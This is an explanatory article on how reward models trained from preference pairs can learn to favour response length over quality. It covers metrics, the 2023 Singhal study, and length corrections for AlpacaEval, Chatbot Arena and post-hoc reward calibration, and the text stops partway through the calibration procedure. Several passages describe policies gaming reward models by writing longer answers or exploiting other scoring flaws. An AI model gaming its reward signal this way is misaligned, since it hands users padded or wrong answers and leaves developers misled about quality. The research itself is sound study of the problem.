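# Detecting whether a reward model has overfit to superficial style such as response length

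## Reward models and how they can learn style in place of quality

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, intended to measure how good the response is. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect judgements instead. People or other AI systems compare two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. They then use its scores as feedback to train the language model, which is called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

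A judgement records which response won but not why. If winning responses tend to be longer, have more bullet points, or sound more confident, a reward model can fit the judgements fairly well by scoring those style features, which can vary while the correctness of the answer stays the same. A reward model that scores style in place of quality will give high scores to long wrong answers, and a policy trained on those scores will tend to write more such answers. Most tests for this fault concern length, which is the easiest style feature to measure.

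### Fitting a score to preference pairs

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks one item over another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ gives

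$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

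$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on a pair is 0.693 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and grows without limit as that score drops.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves it unchanged. Preference pairs can therefore identify a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

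### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 responses per prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Unchecked, this can end in text that scores well and reads badly, so developers charge the policy for straying. They maximise

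$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Two algorithms recur in the experiments on length. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that network's estimate with the average score of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt, and compares each response's score with that average.

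Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ in place of the score. But *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) notes that a reward model can supply the pairs. Developers sample responses, score them, and label a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected, so a bias in the scores passes into the labels.

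### From a small surplus to a rule

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and the chosen response is the longer one in 60 of them. Take a reward model that registers nothing but length and gives the longer response a lead of $d$. Its average loss is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d)$$

When $d = 0$, length has no effect on the score and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls as $d$ rises, reaching its minimum of 0.673 at a lead of $d \approx 0.405$, where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. Beyond that point, the 40 pairs with a shorter winner add more to the loss than the other 60 remove, and at $d = 2$ the loss is 0.927. Training on these pairs therefore produces a mild preference for length, and the resulting model picks the chosen response 60% of the time using length alone.

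A surplus of this size is realistic. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer response was preferred in three datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determined the preferred answer; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

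Registering length is easier than checking a chain of reasoning, and length lowers the loss even on pairs where the network cannot tell which answer is better. A network that could judge quality perfectly would gain little from the 0.02 reduction in loss.

A slight length bias in the data can become much larger when developers use the reward model's scores to select responses or train a policy. The labels favoured the longer response 60 times in 100, but best-of-N selection with a length-only reward model picks the longest response every time. Reinforcement learning can also amplify the bias. For the KL-penalised objective, Lamparth and colleagues give the standard solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used for PPO, a reward lead of 0.405 multiplies the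 odds of the longer response against the shorter one by about 3,300. A real training run need not get anywhere near this optimum, and real reward models respond to more than length, but Singhal and colleagues did find that reward followed length closely in early open models.

### What "overfit to style" means

The word "overfitting" gets attached to several troubles with reward models, and a test for one of them can easily miss another.

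In ordinary overfitting, a reward model fits accidents of its training pairs, and its loss on new pairs from the same source rises. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a toy example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once, and that single comparison favors the third option with probability 0.27. When it does, the training loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises further above the first's, without limit, so the model ranks an option with zero reward highest. The usual precaution is to stop training early. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, though eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and compared had two passes. This kind of overfitting is simple to detect by measuring the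 loss on held-out pairs.

By contrast, "overfit to style" here means relying on a style feature that predicts the label but does not make the answer better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Held-out pairs from the same source have the same surplus of longer winners, so accuracy on them is also about 80% and does not reveal the problem. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Loose lips sink ships* that such a reward model can do almost perfectly on held-out pairs and still fail on data from elsewhere. It has not overfitted in the strict statistical sense, because the style pattern it learned generalises very well to new pairs from the same source.

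Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and the response's other features. This definition is relative to a particular collection of prompts and responses, so a feature can be spurious in one collection and informative in another. Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind does not settle which features are spurious. Liu and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which quality and an artefact are perfectly correlated, where a model in which the artefact drives preference fits the data as well as one in which it does not. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the labels still fit more than one explanation.

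Over-optimisation happens later, to the policy. As training against the reward model continues, true quality first rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Lambert contrasts this with ordinary overfitting, where training and test accuracy measure the same task on different data. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at raising the reward model's score, but that is a different task from improving true quality.

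A reward model can rely on length without doing harm, provided nobody optimises a policy against it. A policy can also exploit flaws unrelated to length, such as rare tokens that raise the score. An increase in the length of a policy's answers during training is therefore some evidence about the reward model, but it does not show that the model rewarded length.

### When a longer answer deserves its score

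A good three-paragraph explanation of how vaccines work is usually better than a good one-line explanation because it contains more information. Scoring the longer answer higher is then correct, and a reward model that does so will produce scores that correlate with length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to optimise because it may correlate with informativeness.

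The correlation alone therefore proves little. Length bias is a fault in which length alone changes the reward, with correctness and useful content held fixed, and it can favour either long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard close to this one. Under that standard, reward may vary with length overall but not between equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer above a right one. Some recent reward models fail by penalising correct answers that are wordy, which a test that checked only for a preference for long answers would miss.

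Preference labels are poorly suited to checking this standard because they already reflect annotators' taste for length. If annotators favour padding, a reward model that also favours it will agree with them and appear to judge quality well. Statistical methods can estimate how much of a preference is associated with length, but they have the same problem when preferences are their only data.

A correctness label from outside the preference data avoids this problem. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and a program passes or fails its unit tests, regardless of anyone's opinion of the writing. A researcher can then compare a long correct answer and a short correct answer with the same wrong answer. If the reward model ranks the short correct answer above the wrong one and the long correct answer below it, correctness cannot explain why it ranks the two correct answers differently.

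This is an advance, but correctness is only one part of quality, and a longer correct solution may also be clearer or more tedious. Also, where a program can check the answer, developers can often train on the check itself and skip the reward model. They need reward models most for open-ended requests, where no such check exists.

### Measures of accuracy and correlation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%.

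The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities, such as reward and length, follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw values, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other increases, even if the relationship is curved.

Either correlation can be pooled or within-prompt. A pooled correlation combines all responses to all prompts. A within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt's responses, then averaged over prompts. Singhal and colleagues used within-prompt correlations, with eight responses per prompt.

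The correlation between length and score can be positive across pooled prompts but negative within each prompt. Suppose three answers to an arithmetic problem have lengths of 10, 20 and 30 words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, while three essays on another prompt have lengths of 400, 410 and 420 words and scores of 7, 6 and 5. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.94, which suggests that the reward model strongly favors length. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, and best-of-N selection would pick the shortest response both times. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of scores on each prompt, so the gap in scores between the arithmetic answers and the essays may be meaningless. Fein and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier length corrections work on a pooled statistic, and that their benefit need not carry over to choosing among responses to one prompt.

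### RewardBench

The best-known collection of test pairs is RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and reward models are scored on pairwise accuracy. The main set has 358 items of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. Many pairs have a verifiable reason for the verdict, such as a bug or a false statement. This deliberately departs from the older practice of testing on held-out preference data, where disagreement among annotators caps accuracy at roughly 60 to 70%. With a ceiling that low, a rule that always picks the longer response and is right 63% of the time can look like a reasonably good reward model.

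RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and written by people. In most of its sections, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

A high score on either benchmark does not rule out length bias. Lambert and colleagues report that in many of the code pairs in the original RewardBench, the correct and incorrect versions differ by only one or two tokens. These pairs are a demanding test of whether a reward model can detect a bug, but they barely test for length bias because the two programs are nearly the same length.

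## The 2023 study that measured how far reward follows length

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers had noticed this by 2020, and most treated it as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the reward model was the cause, and in 2023 they devised several measurements to test this. Most later tests for length bias are based on these measurements.

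Singhal and colleagues built all their main models on Llama-7B and trained a separate reward model and policy for each of three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers averaging 169 tokens, Stack Exchange has 100,000 pairs of answers averaging 236 tokens, and RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies averaging 45 tokens. A language model wrote both replies in each RLCD pair, and cues in its prompt, such as a request for unhelpful output, determined which one counted as rejected, so no person judged them.

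PPO lengthened the average answer in all three settings, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Newer models behave similarly. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO doubled its average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescaled the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens and matched or beat the quality gains of ordinary GRPO, so those gains did not require longer answers.

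### Always choosing the longer answer

The simplest diagnostic doesn't involve a reward model at all. Take $n$ preference pairs, predict that the longer response won each time, and count how often this is right:

$$A_{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{len}(y_{c,i}) > \mathrm{len}(y_{r,i})\big]$$

Picking the response with more words gives accuracies from 55.7% on WebGPT to 63.1% on RLCD. The trained reward models scored 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack Exchange and 80% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the seven-billion-parameter reward model was less than six percentage points more accurate than word count alone.

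That comparison reflects poorly on the reward model, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on length, because $A_{\text{len}}$ is a property of the labels. Two reward models could both reach 61.5% accuracy, one by following length and the other by recognising good answers a little better than chance.

Splitting preference pairs by which response is longer helps to show whether a reward model favors length more than the labels do. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, did this for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, using dialogue preferences in which the chosen response was longer 58% of the time. When the chosen response was longer, both models were right in about 81% of pairs. When it was shorter, accuracy fell to 57% for the Qwen model and 48% for the Gemma model, slightly worse than guessing. These figures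 imply that the Qwen model picked the longer response in about 65% of all pairs ($0.58 \times 80.7 + 0.42 \times 43.1$) and the Gemma model in about 69%, both above the 58% in the labels.

A gap of this kind could also arise without length bias, if the pairs with a short winner are harder. One way to check is to run several reward models on the same pairs, as Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. On RewardBench, FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, was right in 95.1% of pairs with a longer winner and 77.9% of the rest. The 2-billion-parameter GRM scored 89.9% and 89.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scored 96.7% and 95.7%. If difficulty explained FsfairX's gap, the other two models should also have done much worse on the second group, but their accuracy dropped by at most one percentage point.

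The same count works for general-purpose language models that developers use as judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results for 1,135 RewardBench pairs whose answers differed appreciably in length. The preferred answer was longer in 49.9% of them. GPT-6 picked the longer answer in 49.4% of the pairs, and a judge called JEV did so in 49.3%. Neither showed any net preference for length on this test.

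RewardBench suits this test because its preferred responses are long about as often as they are short. The original pairs in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing quality, are unsuitable because the output designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. On such data, a perfect judge of quality and a word counter would choose the same output almost every time. The researchers had to generate new outputs with the length difference reversed, and they warned that regenerating an answer to a target length may also change its quality.

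### Correlation among responses to one prompt

Singhal and colleagues next looked at the reward models' scores directly, through the within-prompt Pearson correlation between length and reward. With eight responses to each of $M$ prompts, it is

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{corr}\big((\ell_{i1},\dots,\ell_{i8}),\,(r_{i1},\dots,r_{i8})\big)$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the length of the $j$-th response to prompt $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is its reward. The averages were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. A correlation of 0.72 means that a straight line in length accounts for about half the variation in reward. These are large numbers, given that the labels favoured the longer response only slightly.

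The correlation between reward and length can also be negative. When the same researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation was about −0.3, and PPO against that model did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so a reward for harmlessness can favour shorter answers. This result also counts against the old view that PPO lengthens answers whatever the reward.

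Shen and colleagues published a similar plot the same year, showing reward against length for 4,000 outputs scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They described the correlation as strong, but the Pearson coefficients in their appendix are more modest, at 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for reward models built on BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca respectively. Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness may have weakened the correlations, if one favors longer responses and the other shorter ones.

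Across those three models, a higher length correlation went with less lengthening of the policy's answers, the opposite of what one would expect. On the same dialogue data, PPO lengthened outputs by 2% for the BLOOMZ policy, whose reward model had the highest correlation, by 7% for the LLaMA policy, and by 34% for the Alpaca policy, whose reward model had the lowest. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and the policies differed as well as the reward models. Still, ranking reward models by length correlation does not reliably predict how long their policies' answers will become.

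More recent coefficients are mostly lower, though they measure slightly different things and can't be compared directly with 0.72, which is an average of within-prompt correlations among samples from a single policy. Fein and colleagues report Spearman correlations on RewardBench 2 of 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute and 0.27 for one from the Skywork series; some other recent models penalise length. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The highest-scoring response was the longest for only 30.8% of prompts, and the paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That may be right, but a random choice among five responses would pick the longest 20% of the time, so the reward model picked it about one and a half times as often as chance.

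A single coefficient also doesn't show the shape of the relationship. Zhao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to reward against length and found that reward rose steeply, in a nearly straight line, up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or in some cases fell slightly. A high correlation among short replies is therefore a poor guide to the relationship among answers of a thousand tokens. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided assuming a straight line by sampling 50 responses per prompt, ranking them by reward and averaging the length at each rank. This is useful in practice because best-of-N selection uses only the top rank.

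Even if the within-prompt correlation really is 0.7, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that this shows the reward model rewards length. Six language-model judges graded answers to 24 open-ended exam questions against official marking schemes. Within a question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, about as high as in the 2023 experiments. Yet the answers came from two families of models, one writing about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875.

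Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of what the question asks for is both longer and better, so length tracks completeness among answers to the same question. The comparison between families is not a controlled experiment, and if the wordier family's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have offset the difference. Even so, a high within-prompt correlation is compatible with a judge that gives length little or no credit.

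Completeness can also become a problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on checklists, whose answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, but meeting the criteria that reward leaving something out had essentially no relationship with length. Longer answers also made more claims, and each extra claim could be false. The researchers rightly decline to infer causation, because they compared responses from eight stages of training, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

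### How much of the reward gain comes from longer answers

Correlations describe the reward model. Singhal and colleagues also wanted to know what PPO had done with it, so they asked how much of the increase in reward would remain if answers had stayed the same length. They sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket, and weighted each difference by the number of outputs in the bucket. They called the result the non-length reward gain (NRG):

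$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b^{\text{before}} + n_b^{\text{after}}}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bucket $b$, $\bar r_b$ is the average reward of those outputs, and $N$ is the total number of outputs from both models. Dividing NRG by the overall gain $\Delta R$ gives the share of the gain that does not come from a shift towards longer answers.

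An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each model produces 100 outputs, which all fall into two buckets.

| Invented example | 100–119 tokens | 200–219 tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 outputs, average 1.0 | 20 outputs, average 3.0 | 1.40 |
| After training | 20 outputs, average 1.2 | 80 outputs, average 3.1 | 2.72 |

The overall gain is 1.32. Reward rose by 0.2 in one bucket and 0.1 in the other, and each bucket holds 100 of the 200 outputs, so NRG is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. That is $0.15/1.32$, or about 11%, of the overall gain. The other 1.17 comes from moving 60% of the outputs into a bucket where the average reward is 1.95 higher.

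Under standard PPO, the share of the reward improvement that did not come with longer answers was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack Exchange and 27.2% on RLCD. On WebGPT, then, nearly all the improvement came with longer answers.

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT may be unreliable, because a bucket contributes a difference only if both models have outputs in it, and the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers shorter. The share rose to 15.1%, but the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The Stack Exchange figure has a different weakness. Answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so PPO had little room to raise reward by lengthening them.

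Mixing prompts in a bucket can also make its average misleading. Suppose an essay prompt gets a long answer scoring 5 both before and after training, while an arithmetic prompt gets a short answer scoring 0 before and a long answer scoring 1 after. The long bucket's average falls from 5 to 3, although neither prompt's score went down. Such drops can be meaningless because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. The overall gain avoids this problem because it compares the same prompts before and after training.

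Most importantly, the calculation doesn't show why longer answers score higher. If the 200-token answers in the invented example contain a correct derivation that the shorter ones omit, the 1.17 is justified. The part of the gain that comes with length is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on how much length bias contributes than as an estimate of it.

### Training on length alone

If PPO mostly makes answers longer, perhaps the learned reward model is dispensable. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing it with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

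$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at 1 when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls linearly as the answer gets shorter or longer. With $L = 156$, the target for WebGPT, a 78-token answer earns 0.5 regardless of its content. The targets were 250 tokens for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD.

The researchers compared the resulting policies using AlpacaFarm, a simulated panel of twelve annotators built on OpenAI models. For each of 500 prompts, the panel chose between each policy's answer and the starting model's. The researchers also included a cruder control that requires no training, in which they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

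| Average length in tokens, and win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward in every comparison. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

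This is the study's easiest result to overstate, because the win rates come from language models that may favour longer answers. If the panel shares the reward model's bias, both policies can win comparisons by writing more, and a tie is weak evidence about the quality of either. The learned reward might have made answers more accurate in ways the panel did not detect. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may have a length bias, so they put more weight on their other measurements.

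Picking the longest of eight answers barely changed the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD, so the panel was not simply favoring longer answers on those datasets. On Stack Exchange it raised the win rate to 57%, almost as high as training did, so the panel may have favored length there. Length alone also doesn't explain why PPO with the length-only reward beat this control on WebGPT with shorter answers. The researchers hypothesize that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely produce, and so pushes the policy to reach its target length with more descriptive text. The poor results without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD are consistent with this hypothesis.

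The experiment shows that a win rate from this panel could not distinguish a learned reward model from a token counter. Tasks with checkable answers could test whether the reward model had learned anything beyond length, and a length-only scorer is a useful baseline there too.

### Balancing the preference data

If reward models learn to favour length because the chosen response in the training data is usually the longer one, balancing the data should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until, at each size of difference, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. They also tried a less direct remedy, adding 25% more pairs in which the chosen response was written for the prompt and the rejected one was taken from a different prompt.

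| Accuracy, and within-prompt correlation with length | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the positive correlation and nearly all the accuracy. This suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length, though balancing also shrinks the training set, which may account for some of the loss. But in the third row, adding mismatched pairs halved the correlation and slightly raised accuracy, so a reward model for WebGPT can evidently rely much less on length without becoming less accurate.

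RLCD is the stranger case because the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, when length no longer predicted the label. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias can be hard to remove. It could equally mean that the reward model had learned to score something like detail, which long replies usually have more of. Balancing removes the link between length and the label, but length still correlates with other features of the text.

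The policies trained on these reward models are perhaps more instructive than the table, because they show that choosing a reward model on accuracy and length correlation alone would have been a mistake in both cases. On Stack Exchange, the balanced reward model had lost eight points of accuracy, but its policy wrote much shorter answers than the standard PPO policy (148 tokens against 257) and won 57% of comparisons with it. On RLCD, adding mismatched pairs lowered the reward model's length correlation and left its accuracy unchanged, but its policy wrote longer answers than the standard one (112 tokens against 94) and won only 44% of comparisons.

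### Confident mistakes

The last diagnostic looks at individual training pairs. Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded how far the chosen response led the rejected one after each pass. Leaving out the noisy first epoch, the average lead for pair $i$ is

$$\bar c_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=2}^{5}\big[r_e(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_e(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]$$

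A large positive value means the model scored the chosen response well above the rejected one, and a large negative value means the opposite. The researchers grouped pairs by this value and calculated how often the longer response was the chosen one in each group.

Most pairs had confidence close to zero, so the reward models had learned little about them even after repeated exposure. The remaining pairs showed a clear link to length. The longer response was usually the preferred one in pairs the model got confidently right and the rejected one in pairs it got confidently wrong, so the model usually scored the longer response higher in both cases. Errors unrelated to length would not have produced this pattern. It was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest share of reward gain not due to length.

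Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, dominates training. They tested a version of this idea by retraining on roughly the half of the data where confidence was low. The within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, so easy pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

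Noisy labels could also make the plot slope this way, even for a reward model that judges quality well. If better answers tend to be longer and annotators sometimes mark the wrong one, most of the model's confident disagreements with the labels would be annotator mistakes, and most of those mistakes would favor the shorter answer. WebGPT's human preference labels are probably noisy enough that some of the reward model's confident "mistakes" may have been correct.

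## Estimating the effect of length and subtracting it

If a score depends partly on length, a researcher can try to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The size of the subtraction measures the bias, and the remainder should reflect the content of the answer. Two such methods appeared in 2024, one for correcting a language-model judge's verdicts and the other for correcting a reward model's scores. Neither needs new labels or retraining, but each depends on an assumption about how good long answers really are.

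### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for chatbots with 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a GPT-4 judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily manipulate the win rate by changing how much detail the model gives. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

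Their remedy is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$,

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so extra length matters less as the gap widens. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all models together, and fit the other coefficients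 separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5, $\phi_m$ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the predicted chance of winning is 57%, compared with 38% without the length term.

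The regression holds the model and the instruction fixed and estimates what the judge would have preferred had the two answers been equally long. It does not control for their content, so if a model's longer answers win more often because they are more complete, $\phi_m$ includes that advantage and the correction removes it.

The correction works fairly well as a defence against manipulation. Changing how much detail the baseline model is asked for now moves its win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Models with short answers gained most. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places.

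The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to human opinion. Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is not decisive, since the test comparing the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07, and simply dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference reached 0.96. Arena voters may also be biased toward long answers, but if their bias were as strong as GPT-4's, removing the effect of length should have made agreement worse. The rise suggests that GPT-4 had the stronger length bias, but it doesn't show how much bias the voters had.

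The regression can also go wrong when a model's answers are rarely as long as the baseline's, because the prediction at equal length then rests on very few cases. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

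### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's own ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, in which each chatbot has a strength $\beta$. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Each $z_k$ is a scaled difference in one style feature, such as length or the number of Markdown headers, lists or bold phrases, and $\gamma_k$ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. The corrected ranking uses only the chatbots' strengths. The Arena uses the same style coefficients for every pair of chatbots, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate length coefficient for each model.

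*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) reported that controlling for length and Markdown changed the ranking. The paper offered this as an explanation for why GPT-4o mini ranked so high at the time and Claude so low.

This correction is harder to check than AlpacaEval's. Dubois and colleagues could compare a corrected machine judge with human votes, but here the regression corrects the human votes themselves, so a changed ranking only shows that style and votes are related. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emotional tone and conceded that the analysis remains observational. A positive tone or greater length might go with better answers, in which case the regression would remove some quality along with the style.

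### Subtracting a fitted curve from the reward

AlpacaEval's regression needs to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answered. A reward model often scores responses for which nobody has such a table. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore proposed a correction that uses only the scores and the lengths. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on length alone:

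$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y))$$

They estimate $b$ with locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve to a scatterplot without assuming the curve's overall shape. The procedure has five steps.

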